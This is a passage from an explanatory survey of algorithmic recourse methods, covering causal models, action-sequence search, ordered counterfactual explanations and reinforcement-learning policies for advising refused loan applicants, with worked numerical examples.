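An applicant who skipped the course scored 0.5. Taking it would raise her score to 1.5 in the world without the reversal, which is enough, but leave it at 0.5 in the world with the reversal. The distribution of scores with the course is the same in both worlds, and so is the distribution without it. Even a randomised trial could not distinguish the two worlds, because it never records the same person's score with and without the course at once.

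A complete reversal is far-fetched, but the lender still has to assume it won't happen, and it cannot test that assumption with the data it has.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues offer two methods that need only the causal graph. The first assumes that each feature is some function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. It averages over the functions that could fit the data, and recommends an action only if the classifier's expected score clears the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average outcome of an action among people who match the applicant on every feature that the action cannot affect.

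They tested both methods on a simulated loan problem with seven features, where they knew the true equations. With a logistic regression as the classifier, recommendations based on a single set of fitted linear equations worked for only 19% of people. The averaging method worked for everyone, at a cost of 18.0, compared with 15.8 for a search that used the true equations. The method based on similar people worked for 94%, at a cost of 23.7. When the classifier was a random forest instead, the same linear equations worked for 94% of people. So a lender that doesn't know the equations can still give fairly reliable advice, but it has to ask people to do somewhat more than they need to.

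Majumdar and Valera use neural networks to learn the equations from the graph and the data. They then train another network to produce the recommendations, so the lender doesn't have to solve a new search problem for every applicant. In their tests, the results come close to those of a method with perfect causal knowledge. Their approach still assumes that the graph is correct and has no loops, and that no hidden factor influences two features at once.

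The causal graph may be uncertain, because several graphs often fit the data equally well. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose lender cannot tell from the data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under either graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both. Li and colleagues therefore search for the easiest action that succeeds under every graph that fits the data, or under a chosen share of them.

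Their simulations show how hard this becomes with many features. They used 1,000 refused people and 20 features linked in a chain that 20 different graphs could explain. When an action had to work under all 20 graphs, the method found one for 341 people, and it succeeded for 251 of them in the simulated world. When an action had to work under only 80% of the graphs, the method found one for 436 people, but it succeeded for only 184. Fewer people succeeded because the true graph could be among the four on which an action was allowed to fail. All 436 actions had passed the method's own check, so a lender would have had no warning that most of them would fail.

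In a smaller loan study, restrictions on what people could do mattered more than the number of graphs. If applicants could add to their savings directly, the stricter method found an action for more than 90% of them. If they could not, it found one for 20% with four candidate graphs and about 2% with eight. Other recent work still takes the causal model as given. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which studies how people's responses to recommendations affect the classifier, leaves uncertainty about the graph to future research.

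Even with the true model, the outcome would be uncertain, because a person's unobserved circumstances change between one application and the next. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who skipped office hours and failed an exam. In their model, attending office hours adds 1 point, and the score also depends on ability, stress and sleep. The student scored 0 and needs 1 to pass. If everything unobserved stayed the same, attending office hours would be enough. Ability does stay the same, but stress and sleep are drawn again at random for the second attempt, so a student who attends has only a one-half chance of passing. Another student might pass the second time without attending.

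Plečko and colleagues therefore aim to estimate the probability that an action succeeds rather than predict a single outcome. If circumstances vary after the action in the same way as before it, they can do this from ordinary data plus an assumption about how strongly a person's results before and after acting are related. With records of the same people before and after they acted, they can check that assumption and, where it fails, estimate the effects directly. Lenders presumably hold such records for customers who reapplied, although these customers may differ from those who give up.

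### What an end state can still tell someone

Wachter and colleagues, whose counterfactuals describe only the classifier, recognized the difficulty with income. They suggested calculating the effect of a change in income together with a change of career, so that the result describes a realistic situation. Critics of one-step advice object to using counterfactuals as instructions, but still accept them as a way to audit a classifier or find mistakes in a person's record.

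That complaint is right, but a more detailed letter could also solve the problem, without a causal model. The refused applicant knew that a new job would reset her years of service, but not that the bank counted them. If the letter had read "with an income of $55,000 and at least one year in your job, you would have been approved", she could have foreseen the second refusal. If it had added that the bank treats a year in the job like $5,000 of income, she could also have worked out that a new employer would need to pay her $60,000, though this would have revealed the ratio between two of the bank's weights.

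## Searching for a sequence of real-world actions

Even if the refused applicant knew every feature the bank considers, she would still have to work out what to do first. A program could do that for her if it chose among real-world actions, such as changing employers, and was given the effect of each action on every feature. Ramakrishnan, Lee and Albarghouthi (2020) built such a program in *Synthesizing Action Sequences for Modifying Model Decisions*. They treat advice as a short list of instructions for a person to carry out, and they borrow from program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs to meet a stated goal.

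### Actions, costs and preconditions

A domain expert first lists the possible actions. Each action changes a person's features, often by an adjustable amount, such as how much money to save. An action can change several features at once. For example, getting a degree also raises a person's age.

The expert gives each action a cost, which can depend on the person as well as the amount. Getting a credit card, for example, is much easier for someone with a credit history than for someone who has just arrived on a work visa. Each action also has a precondition, a yes-or-no test that the person must pass before taking it. Renting a car might require being over 21.

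The program then looks for the cheapest feasible sequence that ends in approval:

min c₁(x₀, r₁) + c₂(x₁, r₂) + … + cₖ(xₖ₋₁, rₖ), subject to f(xₖ) = approve and every precondition being true when its action starts

Here x₀ is the person's current record, x₁ is the record after the first action, and so on up to xₖ. The amounts of the actions are r₁ to rₖ, and each c is the cost of one action. The program chooses the actions, their order and their amounts.

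Suppose the invented bank's expert writes this list for the applicant, who earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has one year in her job:

| Action | Effect | Precondition | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change jobs | Income becomes $55,000, years in the job become 0 | None | 5 |
| Repay $5,000 | Debt falls by $5,000 | Income of at least $50,000 | 3 |
| Wait a year | Years in the job rise by 1 | None | 4 |

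There are 12 sequences of one or two actions, and only two of them get her the loan. If she changes jobs and then repays $5,000, she scores 11 − 4.5 + 0 = 6.5, at a cost of 8. If she changes jobs and then waits a year, she scores 11 − 6 + 1 = 6, at a cost of 9. Waiting three years in her current job would also work, at a cost of 12. The program therefore returns the sequence with the lowest cost, which is to change jobs and then repay $5,000.

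She can't do this in the reverse order, because she can't afford the repayment on $40,000 a year. A counterfactual explanation could describe the same end state, an income of $55,000 and a debt of $15,000, but after reading it she might try to reduce the debt first.

### An outer search and an inner one

The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of available actions. If actions can repeat, seven actions make 2,800 sequences of up to four steps. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report about 15 seconds of computing per sequence, so checking them one at a time would take nearly 12 hours for each person. They ran the sequences in parallel on rented machines.

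The outer search starts from an empty sequence. It repeatedly adds one action to a sequence it has already tried and runs the inner search to find the best amounts. When it reaches a limit, such as four steps, it returns the lowest-cost sequence that changes the decision and meets every precondition.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the next sequence to try. Trying short sequences first worked well when one or two steps were enough, but poorly for longer plans. Longer plans were better found by extending the sequence with the best result so far, or by adding the action whose features most affected the classifier's output, though neither method was best on every dataset.

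The inner search comes from work on fooling neural networks. An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels very slightly so that a network mistakes, say, a dog for a panda. Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner, replacing the pixels with the amounts in a fixed sequence of actions. Their program adjusts the amounts to minimise

w · max(0, refusal score − approval score) + total cost + penalties for missed preconditions

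The two scores are the network's raw outputs for the person's final record. The first term is zero when approval is at least as likely as refusal. The weight w serves the same purpose as λ in Wachter and colleagues' formula, and the program adjusts w as it runs.

This kind of search needs quantities that change smoothly, so the program replaces each yes-or-no precondition with a penalty that rises steeply as the person falls short. For the rule that repayment needs an income of at least $50,000, the penalty could be e^(−(income − 50,000)/1,000), which is about 0.007 at $55,000, 1 at $50,000 and about 22,000 at $40,000. Because the penalty is only 1.1 at $49,900, the inner search might end at an income just below $50,000, and the program would then have to discard the plan.

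The method works for any classifier whose output varies smoothly, while Ustun and colleagues' solver needs a linear one. However, the method cannot prove that a plan is optimal or that no plan exists. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that even very limited planning problems with numerical quantities are undecidable, so no procedure can settle every case.

### Results on loans, mortgages and incomes

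Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the program on three datasets, each with its own neural network. German Credit and a set of mortgages from the American housing finance company Fannie Mae concern loan risk, and Adult concerns whether a person's income is high. They wrote seven actions for German Credit, six for Adult and five for Fannie Mae, then picked 100 people from each dataset whom its network had classified unfavourably.

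With sequences of up to four actions, the program found a plan for all 100 people in German Credit, 90 of 100 in Adult and 62 of 100 in Fannie Mae. It may have missed plans for the other 48 people because its list of actions was too short, the plans needed more than four steps, or the inner search got stuck. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that it found fewer plans for Fannie Mae because the network for that dataset is much deeper than the other two.

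Naumann and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation*, ran the same program on their own samples of 100 people each from German Credit and Adult, using the original actions, costs and networks. They limited sequences to two actions because longer ones took too long to compute on a free cloud service. They could use all 100 Adult cases but only 85 of the German Credit cases, because the program broke constraints or found no feasible plan in the other 15.

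They also compared it with their own method, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best plans found so far. The genetic algorithm usually found lower-cost plans on Adult and did about equally well on German Credit. When the genetic algorithm did much better, the older program had often tried the same actions but chosen amounts that broke a constraint or made the cost too high. The weakness in those cases was the older program's inner search, which treats preconditions as penalties.

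Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested what happens when people follow a plan only approximately. They varied every amount at random by up to a given percentage and counted a plan as robust if it still worked more than 80% of the time. Most German Credit and Fannie Mae plans were quite robust, but only about half of the Adult plans could tolerate changes of up to 3%, such as saving $4,850 instead of $5,000.

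The Adult plans were fragile because most of them ended just past the decision boundary. The formula doesn't require a safety margin, and the plans for the other two datasets seem to have had one by chance. The applicant's plan shows why a margin matters. With a repayment of $5,000, she would still pass if her new job paid $52,500, since 10.5 − 4.5 = 6. If the program could choose any repayment, it would cut the repayment to just over $3,333, the least that brings her score to 6, and she would be refused if her salary were even slightly below $55,000.

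### Which of the steps are actions?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues print one plan, for a Fannie Mae applicant. It has three steps:

1. Increase credit score by 17 points.
2. Reduce loan term by 43 months.
3. Increase interest rate by 0.621.

The first step isn't an action, because a credit score is mutable but not actionable. The plan leaves out the debt payments that would raise the score.

Reducing the loan term is closer to an action, because a borrower can ask for a shorter loan. But taking 43 months off a 30-year mortgage leaves 317 months, which is an odd length to ask a lender for. The lender mostly sets the interest rate, and a borrower can only agree to pay more. If the 0.621 is in percentage points, the last two steps would raise the monthly payment on a $200,000, 30-year loan at 4% from about $955 to about $1,094. It is hard to see why a higher payment would make someone a safer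 borrower, so the network may have picked up a quirk of the data. Varying the amounts at random would not reveal this, because the quirk would still be there.

The order of the steps hardly matters either. The borrower would agree on the term and the rate in the same conversation, and only the credit score takes time to change. The plan is a counterfactual explanation with three changed features, written as a list of instructions. In the appendix of the 2019 version of the paper, all five Fannie Mae actions have the form "change" plus a feature name. Getting a degree, by contrast, is something a person does, and it has a side effect that the program takes into account.

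So a method that can handle real actions will also accept features relabelled as actions, and the reported success rates don't distinguish between the two. The 62 mortgage plans show that the search can change a deep network's decision, but they are weak evidence that it can identify what a borrower should do.

### Bundles of named actions

*Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces* (2024) comes closer to real actions but gives up their order. Each action has a cost and provides certain capabilities, and the person needs the cheapest set of actions that together provide everything she lacks. Mathematicians call this a weighted set cover problem:

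min sum of cⱼ · zⱼ, where every missing capability comes from at least one action with zⱼ = 1

Here cⱼ is the cost of action j, and zⱼ is 1 if the person takes it and 0 if not.

Suppose a hiring model turns down a candidate who lacks statistics, databases and public speaking. A course costing 5 teaches statistics and databases, one costing 4 teaches statistics and public speaking, one costing 2 teaches databases, and a public speaking club costs 3. The cheapest way to learn all three skills is to take the courses costing 4 and 2, for a total of 6. Taking the course costing 5 and joining the club would cost 8.

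One of the paper's tests uses 3,901 foods as the possible actions. On data about waist-to-hip ratios, the paper's advice required two actions, compared with nine for advice that changes features one by one. The person following the advice has less to do because one action can change many features.

The bundle doesn't specify the order of its actions, so the person has to choose it, a limitation the paper acknowledges. This does no harm when any order works, as is probably the case with foods. But if the candidate had to take the database course before the statistics course, the bundle wouldn't show this. Actions in a set cover can also only add capabilities, so a set cover can't represent that changing jobs resets the applicant's years of service to zero.

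Ramakrishnan and colleagues' program can express both, but it uses order only to decide whether a plan is possible. Naumann and Ntoutsi report that the code therefore gives the same cost to two workable orders of the same steps, whereas their own method lets earlier steps reduce the cost of later ones.

### Who writes the list

The main objection to all these methods is that somebody has to specify the actions and their effects, preconditions and costs, and the advice depends largely on these choices. In the loan example, lowering the cost of waiting a year from 4 to 2 makes three years in the present job the lowest-cost plan, at 6, compared with 7 for changing jobs and waiting and still 8 for changing jobs and repaying. The bank's rule and the applicant's finances have not changed, but she would now be told to stay in her job, which would be bad advice if she needs the loan this year.

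Ramakrishnan and colleagues reply that a domain expert can write the list. They admit that the difference between an adversarial attack and a reasonable plan is hard to define, and suggest that an expert could judge this case by case. In their experiments, though, they wrote the actions and costs themselves.

In another test, Ramakrishnan and colleagues took 16 sketches of cats that a network did not recognise as cats and let the program add lines, with a higher cost for longer lines. The program got the network to recognise 11 of them as cats. One solution looked like an extra whisker, but some of the longer solutions looked arbitrary. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to the cost, which ignored whether a line looked realistic, and say it is not obvious how to write one that would take this into account.

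Recent work still relies on hand-written costs. *CARRE* (2026), which recommends ways for a company to keep its customers, lists actions with eligibility rules and exact effects. It uses costs chosen by the researchers, such as 1 for moving a customer to automatic payment and 3.5 for a two-year contract.

*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) discusses ways to compare plans without giving each action a number. One option is to prefer the plan that affects the fewest facts about the world, though this isn't enough on its own because a plan can include pointless actions that affect nothing new. Someone still has to describe the actions and what they require.

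Language models can do some of the writing. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) used one to turn counterfactual explanations about heart disease risk into practical advice. But the researchers also recommend a written guide to every feature, a list of the features people can change, and hand-written rules to catch bad suggestions, such as telling an overweight young patient to exercise less.

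Another approach is to learn from data. The 2024 work on bundles trains a generator on examples of people and their best sets of actions, so that it can advise new people without solving each problem from scratch. This is faster, but somebody has to supply the examples, and if a program produced them from a list of costs, the generator's advice will reflect those costs. *Follow the Herd* (2026) argues that building common sense into costs takes a lot of human effort, and instead learns plausible routes from historical records.

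The objection is probably not fatal, since one-step methods also assign a weight to each change, just less visibly. A written list at least lets Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's panels of experts and affected people see and dispute the weights.

The actions' assumed effects are harder to justify than their costs. The bank knows that changing jobs resets the applicant's years of service to zero, because that is how it keeps its records, but it does not know whether she can find the $55,000 job that the plan depends on.

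## How the order of the steps changes their cost

In the applicant's plan, order affected only whether a step was possible, but it can also change how much effort a step takes. Learning a skill first will probably make it easier to get a better-paid job, while getting the job first may do little to teach the skill. Two methods include this effect in the cost of a plan.

### Counting what earlier steps have already done

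In *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020) look for the changes that would get a person accepted and the best order for making them. They call the result an ordered counterfactual explanation.

Order matters here because features affect one another. Kanamori and colleagues record these effects in an interaction matrix, a table with one row and one column per feature. The entry in row i and column j is the amount by which feature j moves when feature i rises by 1. Their example is a synthetic loan dataset with five features: education, job skill, income, work per day and health. One more point of job skill adds 6 to income. One more unit of work per day adds 4 to income but takes 0.5 off health. Effects also pass along chains. A point of education adds 1 point of job skill, so it adds 6 to income as well. If B is the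 table of direct effects, the full matrix is

M = I + B + B² + B³ + …

where I stands for each feature's one-for-one effect on itself, and each higher power of B adds the effects that pass through one more feature on the way.

The effort of a step is the change still needed once the earlier steps have had their effects:

Δₖ = aₖ − (M₁ₖ · Δ₁ + M₂ₖ · Δ₂ + … + Mₖ₋₁,ₖ · Δₖ₋₁)

Here aₖ is the total planned change in the feature handled at step k, Δₖ is the part of that change the person must make directly, and M₁ₖ is the effect of the first step's feature on the feature at step k. The ordering cost is the sum of the absolute values of the Δs, each multiplied by a scaling factor, such as one over the feature's standard deviation, so that features in different units can be added.

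Suppose an applicant in this dataset would get the loan with 4 more income, 1 more work per day and 3 more health, and set every scaling factor to 1. The cost depends heavily on the order:

| Order | Effort at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Work, income, health | 1 + 0 + 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Health, work, income | 3 + 1 + 0 | 4 |
| Income, health, work | 4 + 3 + 1 | 8 |

If she starts with work, the extra work raises her income by the full 4, so the income step costs nothing. But the work also lowers her health by 0.5, so she then has to raise her health by 3.5. If she starts with health, she has to raise it by only 3, and the work still raises her income by 4. If she starts with income, she has to raise it by 4 herself.

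Kanamori and colleagues prefer the order health, work, income to the order work, income, health because work harms health. But the applicant's final state does not support this preference.

### When a later step undoes an earlier one

The formula adjusts each step for the effects of earlier steps but not later ones. In the order that starts with health, the applicant gains 3 points of health and then takes on the extra work, which lowers her health by 0.5 according to the same matrix, leaving her with 2.5 points rather than 3. To finish with 3, she would have to gain 3.5 at the start, and the total would be 4.5, the same as in the order that starts with work. The health-first order appears to have a lower total only because the formula assumes that later steps don't reduce earlier gains. The missing half point could matter, since Kanamori and colleagues labeled the people in this dataset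 as approved or refused by their income and health.

The assumption that a changed feature keeps its new value comes from causal models, where an intervention fixes a feature and cuts it off from its causes. That's reasonable for a degree, which nobody loses by working longer hours, but less so for health, which longer hours can harm. The applicant could perhaps keep their health at the higher level despite the extra work, but that would take effort the formula doesn't count.

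A program that minimises this cost will tend to put a harmful step after the features it harms, because the harm then adds no cost. This would give bad advice to the invented bank's applicant, who would pass with an income of $50,000 and two years in her job. Suppose the matrix records that moving to a job that pays $10,000 more takes away her one year of service, and count $10,000 or one year as one unit of effort. Moving first costs 1, and building up two years of service afterwards costs 2, for a total of 3. Waiting a year and then moving costs only 1 + 1 = 2, so the program would choose that order. But the move would wipe out both years, and the bank would refuse her with a score of 4. Kanamori and colleagues' program accepts extra rules about order, so someone could forbid this plan if they anticipated the problem.

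*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* builds the same kind of matrix but treats each action as a push, added to the effects of the feature's causes. The final state then depends only on the size of the pushes. Raising income by 4, work by 1 and health by 3 takes pushes of 0, 1 and 3.5, which total 4.5 in any order.

Order still matters on this reading, because it can save the applicant wasted effort. If she first raised her income by 4 and then took on the extra work, her income would rise by 8 in total, twice what she needed. If she starts with the work, she can see how much her income has risen before she tries to raise it any other way. This supports the advice to change causes before their effects, but the advice to leave harmful steps until last holds only where the earlier gain is permanent.

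### Choosing the changes and the order together

Kanamori and colleagues choose the changes and their order together, rather than finding the lowest-cost set of changes first and sorting it afterwards, because the best set may depend on the order. Suppose an applicant needs to raise her income by 6. Raising it directly has an ordering cost of 6. If she first gains one point of job skill, her income rises by 6 as a result, and the ordering cost is 1. The second plan is less sparse because it changes two features instead of one, but she only has to act on job skill.

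The full problem is

min distance cost + γ · ordering cost, subject to the classifier accepting the end state

The distance cost can be any of the usual measures, such as Wachter and colleagues' MAD-weighted distance, and γ sets the weight of the ordering cost. The distance cost still counts both the 6 of income and the point of skill. If that point has a distance cost of 1, the program selects the skill-first plan only when γ is above 0.2. Causal recourse in the style of Karimi and colleagues, as *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes it, is stricter because it counts only the causes a person changes. The ordering cost follows this rule when causes come first, but the distance cost often doesn't.

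Kanamori and colleagues solve the problem as a mixed-integer linear program. Like Ustun and colleagues' integer program, it has a switch for each possible change to a feature, but with a separate set for each step, so one switch might mean "make this change to this feature at step 2". Each feature can change at most once, and each step can change at most one feature. Further constraints calculate the remaining effort at each step and reproduce the classifier's decision. For a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, these constraints assign the applicant to exactly one leaf of every tree. For a neural network, a switch for each neuron records whether it is active. The method therefore covers some non-linear classifiers, but the effects of features on one another must still be linear.

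A short procedure then removes any ordering that makes no difference. If a plan changes education, work per day and job skill, education has to come before skill, but the person can change her work per day at any point.

### How much the ordering saved

Kanamori and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets: credit applications from the scoring company FICO, German loans, wine quality and diabetes. For each dataset, they estimated a causal graph from the data and trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network. They allowed up to four steps and set γ to 1. The comparison method found the changes with the lowest distance cost, then ordered them greedily by taking the lowest-cost remaining step each time.

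The joint method had a lower average total cost in 46 of the 48 comparisons, which covered four distance measures, and tied in the other two. On the FICO data with the neural network and a percentile-based distance, the total fell from 3.35 to 1.57 and the ordering cost from 3.05 to 0.84. The largest reduction was on the German loans with a random forest and the MAD-weighted distance, where the total fell from 6.70 to 1.94. In 30 of the 48 comparisons, the reduction was less than a tenth.

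The direction of these results is unsurprising because the solver can choose the greedy plan, so if it runs to completion, it can't do worse by the measure it optimizes. The averages also don't separate real savings from those that come from putting harmful steps last.

In one diabetes case, the saving from reordering is probably real. Both methods recommended the same four reductions, in insulin, glucose, skin thickness and body mass index. The greedy method put body mass index first, although it depends on the other three in the estimated graph. The joint method started with insulin and put body mass index last, which cut the ordering cost from 0.825 to 0.528. However, these steps are changes in measurements, and the patient still has to work out what actions would produce them.

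The joint method was also slower. On the FICO data with the neural network, it averaged 183 seconds per person, against 12.6 for the greedy method. With a distance that accounts for correlations between features, it averaged 277 seconds on the FICO data for logistic regression and 287 for the random forest. The limit was 300 seconds, so many of those runs must have stopped before the solver could prove that its best plan was the lowest-cost one. On the smaller problems, the solver often finished in a few seconds. Kanamori's doctoral thesis, *Studies on Explainable Machine Learning Based on Integer Linear Optimization* (2022), repeats these results and leaves experiments with users and non-linear effects to future work.

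### Prices that depend on the person's current state

If side effects add up, the total effort is the same in every order, as with the pushes of 0, 1 and 3.5. Order changes the effort needed to reach a given state only if an earlier step changes the effort a later one takes. Naumann and Ntoutsi model this dependence directly.

As in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' program, each action starts from the state left by the previous one, and the classifier evaluates the final state. A later action can therefore undo an earlier gain. If "change jobs" resets years in the job to zero, a plan to wait a year and then change jobs ends in a refusal, so the program discards it.

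The cost of an action is its effort multiplied by a discount between 0 and 1, which depends on the person's state just before the action. Naumann and Ntoutsi illustrate this with someone outside the United States who wants to get a degree, move to the US and become a developer. Studying outside the US halves the effort of the degree. Being in the US halves the effort of getting the job, and so does having a degree, and the program averages those two factors. Efforts of 5 for the degree, 15 for the move and 10 for the job reproduce the totals they report for the first two orders here:

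| Order | Degree | Move | Job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, move, job | 2.5 | 15 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Move, job, degree | 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| Job, move, degree | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |

All three orders lead to the same end state, and each would cost 30 without discounts. No action costs more than its undiscounted effort, but one step can raise the cost of another by removing a discount. For example, moving first doubles the cost of the degree from 2.5 to 5.

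Because of the discounts, the program will also add a step that the classifier doesn't require when the step saves more effort later than it takes. A person might take an evening course for the same reason.

Because the discount averages the factors, adding a factor can raise the job's cost even though nothing about the person or the job market has changed. With both a degree and a US address, the job costs 5. If speaking French were added as a third influence on the job, the discount for a person who doesn't speak it would become (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 3, and the job would cost about 6.7.

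### A search that breeds plans

The program has to choose the actions, their amounts and their order. Naumann and Ntoutsi encode all three by writing each plan as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with two numbers for every available action. The first number determines whether and when the action happens. If it is above 0.5, the plan leaves the action out. The remaining actions run in order of their first numbers, from lowest to highest. The second number sets the amount as a position within the allowed range.

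Suppose the first numbers for the invented bank's three actions are 0.12 for "change jobs", 0.40 for "repay debt" and 0.83 for "wait". The plan is then to change jobs, repay debt and not wait. If she can repay up to $20,000 and the second number for "repay debt" is 0.25, she repays $5,000. Every list of numbers translates into a plan, so the program can mix any two lists and still get a plan, although that plan may break a rule or fail to change the decision. Each action can appear only once in a plan.

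The search starts with 500 such lists and runs for 150 rounds. In each round it keeps the best plans and makes new ones by combining a good plan with a weaker one, taking each number from the better plan 70% of the time. It also adds some random plans so that the search doesn't settle too early. It compares plans on total cost, the distance between the first and last states, and how often the plan changes each feature. A plan counts as one of the best if no other plan is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Plans that change different features can therefore survive together, which gives the person several to choose from. The median number was seven on the Adult income data and four on German Credit.

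The search needs only the classifier's decisions, so it works with any classifier. Unlike Kanamori and colleagues' solver, it cannot prove that the plan it finds has the lowest cost.

### What the comparisons can tell

Naumann and Ntoutsi's genetic search was competitive on cost with Ramakrishnan and colleagues' program, and it was faster. It searched plans of every length in the time the older program took to search plans of one or two actions. However, *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), which used the genetic search as a baseline, notes that more thorough search settings would make it too slow for uses such as a bank's website.

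The genetic search also produced more varied plans. On German Credit, it used all of the available actions across its plans, while the older program used only five. The lowest-cost plans rarely needed more than three actions.

Naumann and Ntoutsi ran their method on Adult with and without discounts. They could not build a sensible set of discounts for German Credit from the available actions. On Adult, more education made it easier to raise capital gains or change occupation, shorter working hours made education easier, and longer hours made it easier to raise capital gains. With these discounts, education became the most common first step, and no plan put it after capital gains. Without them, the first steps were more evenly spread. The discounts produced a more sensible order with almost no change in the plans' undiscounted effort.

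This shows that the search responds to the discounts, but not that the discounts are right. Naumann and Ntoutsi wrote them by hand, and nobody checked whether people who study first find the later steps easier, or by how much. The interaction matrix has an advantage here because a program can estimate it from data, though only if the causal assumptions behind the estimate hold.

*Follow the Herd* proposes learning the costs from records of how people's circumstances changed over time. The cost of moving from one state to another is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that someone in the first state goes on to the second. A move made by 10% of people in a given state costs 2.3, and one made by 1% costs 4.6. As in Naumann and Ntoutsi's method, the cost depends on the person's current state, but no one has to specify discounts. Because the cost measures how common a move is, a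 high cost may mean that few people want to make the move, not that it is difficult.

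## Learning a step-by-step policy by reinforcement learning

Most programs that build plans run a new search for each applicant and return a fixed list of steps. If a step turns out differently from what the program assumed, the applicant needs another search. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, can avoid these repeated searches. It produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state a person might be in. A lender trains the policy once, and each applicant can then follow it from her own starting point and consult it again after every step.

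### Recourse as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning works on a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice made up of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. Shavit and Moses (2019), in *Extracting Incentives from Black-Box Decisions*, used one to work out what an automated decision system encourages people to do. Each state records a person's features and how much time or money she has left. Her only reward is the score the system gives her when that time or money runs out.

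They use this model to show how short-sighted advice fails. In one example, a person moves along a line where the score has a low peak nearby on the left and a higher one further away on the right. She should go left if she has time for at most two steps, but right if she has time for three or more, even if her score gets worse at first. A greedy policy, which always picks the largest immediate gain, takes her left however much time she has. Shavit and Moses prove that following the steepest improvement is optimal for linear and logistic models if a person can move freely in any direction. So planning ahead would add little for the invented bank's applicant if her income, debt and years in the job could change independently. She needs a plan because changing jobs resets her years in the job.

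Shavit and Moses tested the idea on an online credit score estimator from FICO, with actions a person could take in a month, such as opening a card and paying the minimum on the others. Given enough months, an average American household with no debt did best by opening several cards at the start, which lowered its score at first but raised it later. The greedy policy opened only one, because a second would have lowered the score immediately. For a household with a sudden debt of $10,000, the greedy policy skipped a payment in the first month, and the interest forced the household into bankruptcy in the second. The far-sighted policy declared bankruptcy immediately so the household could start rebuilding its score. The reward depends only on the score, so the policy does not account for bankruptcy's other effects on a family.

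When Shavit and Moses let the program change the estimator's ten answers directly, it recommended having less card debt, which isn't an action, or opening more cards without any new credit inquiries, which is impossible.

They found their policies by searching separately from each starting state. They also trained a neural network policy, but it generally did worse than the greedy one.

### A policy for a three-by-three grid

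In *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models*, Verma, Hines and Dickerson (2021) had more success with FastAR, a method that learns a policy. Their simplest example has two features, a and b, which can each be 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine states. A person can raise or lower either feature by 1, and the classifier approves only people at (2, 2). Every action loses 1 point, and someone at (2, 2) takes one last action to finish, which earns 10.

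The value of a state is the total that a person can still earn from there if she acts as well as possible. At (2, 2) it is 10 − 1 = 9. Each step further away takes off another point:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| a = 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| a = 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The best policy is to move to the neighbouring state with the highest value. Someone at (0, 0) needs four steps to reach approval and can take them in six orders, each with a value of 5. The same table gives the best next step for people who start in any other state.

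A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Verma and colleagues use 0.99 in their experiments, so a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay. This lowers the value at (0, 0) from 5 to about 4.7, and longer routes lose a little more.

### Side effects and chance

In a second example, a stands for age group and b for education, and the state also includes race. Neither age nor education can go down, and no action changes race. Because studying takes time, raising education by one level has a 50% chance of moving the person up one age group and otherwise leaves her age group unchanged.

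This changes the best advice. Suppose that, as before, the classifier approves only people at the top of both scales, and that a person in the oldest group stays there. For someone at the bottom of both scales, studying first is now worth 6 points, and waiting to get older first is worth 5.75. Studying first is better because each level of education may also move her up an age group, which saves her one action on average. Unlike a fixed list of steps, the policy can adapt to her age when she finishes her education: if she is still in the youngest group, it tells her to wait, and if she has already reached the oldest group, she is done.

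Verma and colleagues also illustrate the idea with a 25-year-old applicant who was refused and has only finished high school. A degree may take three or four years, with or without a part-time job, and the job afterwards may pay 60,000 or 80,000. Each combination leads to a different accepted state, so no single end state describes what will happen to this person.

In the general method, the program first checks whether an action is allowed. If it isn't, the person's features stay the same. Otherwise, the program changes the chosen feature and uses a structural causal model to update any features that depend on it. Few lenders have a full model, so FastAR also accepts simple rules, such as "age cannot fall" or "if education rises, age rises". Without a model or rules, it lets any feature change to any value, and its plans become one-step counterfactual explanations split into several steps.

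As in causal recourse, an action in FastAR is defined by the feature it increases, so a pay raise and a better-paid job elsewhere count as the same action. A Markov decision process could include changing employers as a separate action, as Shavit and Moses did with opening a credit card, but someone would have to define it.

### What the policy earns

FastAR's reward for each step has three parts:

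reward = − effort of the action − λ · distance to the nearest real person's record + outcome

The outcome is 100 if the classifier accepts the new state, and otherwise the classifier's probability of acceptance. Without these small values, a program that starts with random actions might never reach an accepted state and would have nothing to learn from. The program has no incentive to delay acceptance to collect more of them, since a refused state earns less than half a point and a one-step delay takes a full point off the 100.

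The middle part discourages routes through unlikely states, such as the youngest age group with the highest education, and λ sets its weight. Realism was hard to increase without losing validity. On Credit Default, one of the datasets below, validity fell from almost 100% at λ = 0.1 to 79% at λ = 1 and 6% at λ = 100. On German Credit, it fell from 97% at λ = 0.1 to 41% at λ = 10, while the average distance to a real record shrank only from 0.72 to 0.62. Verma and colleagues explain that a larger penalty makes an effective policy harder to learn. The main results use λ = 0.1, at which the penalty has almost no effect.

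### Training once for everybody

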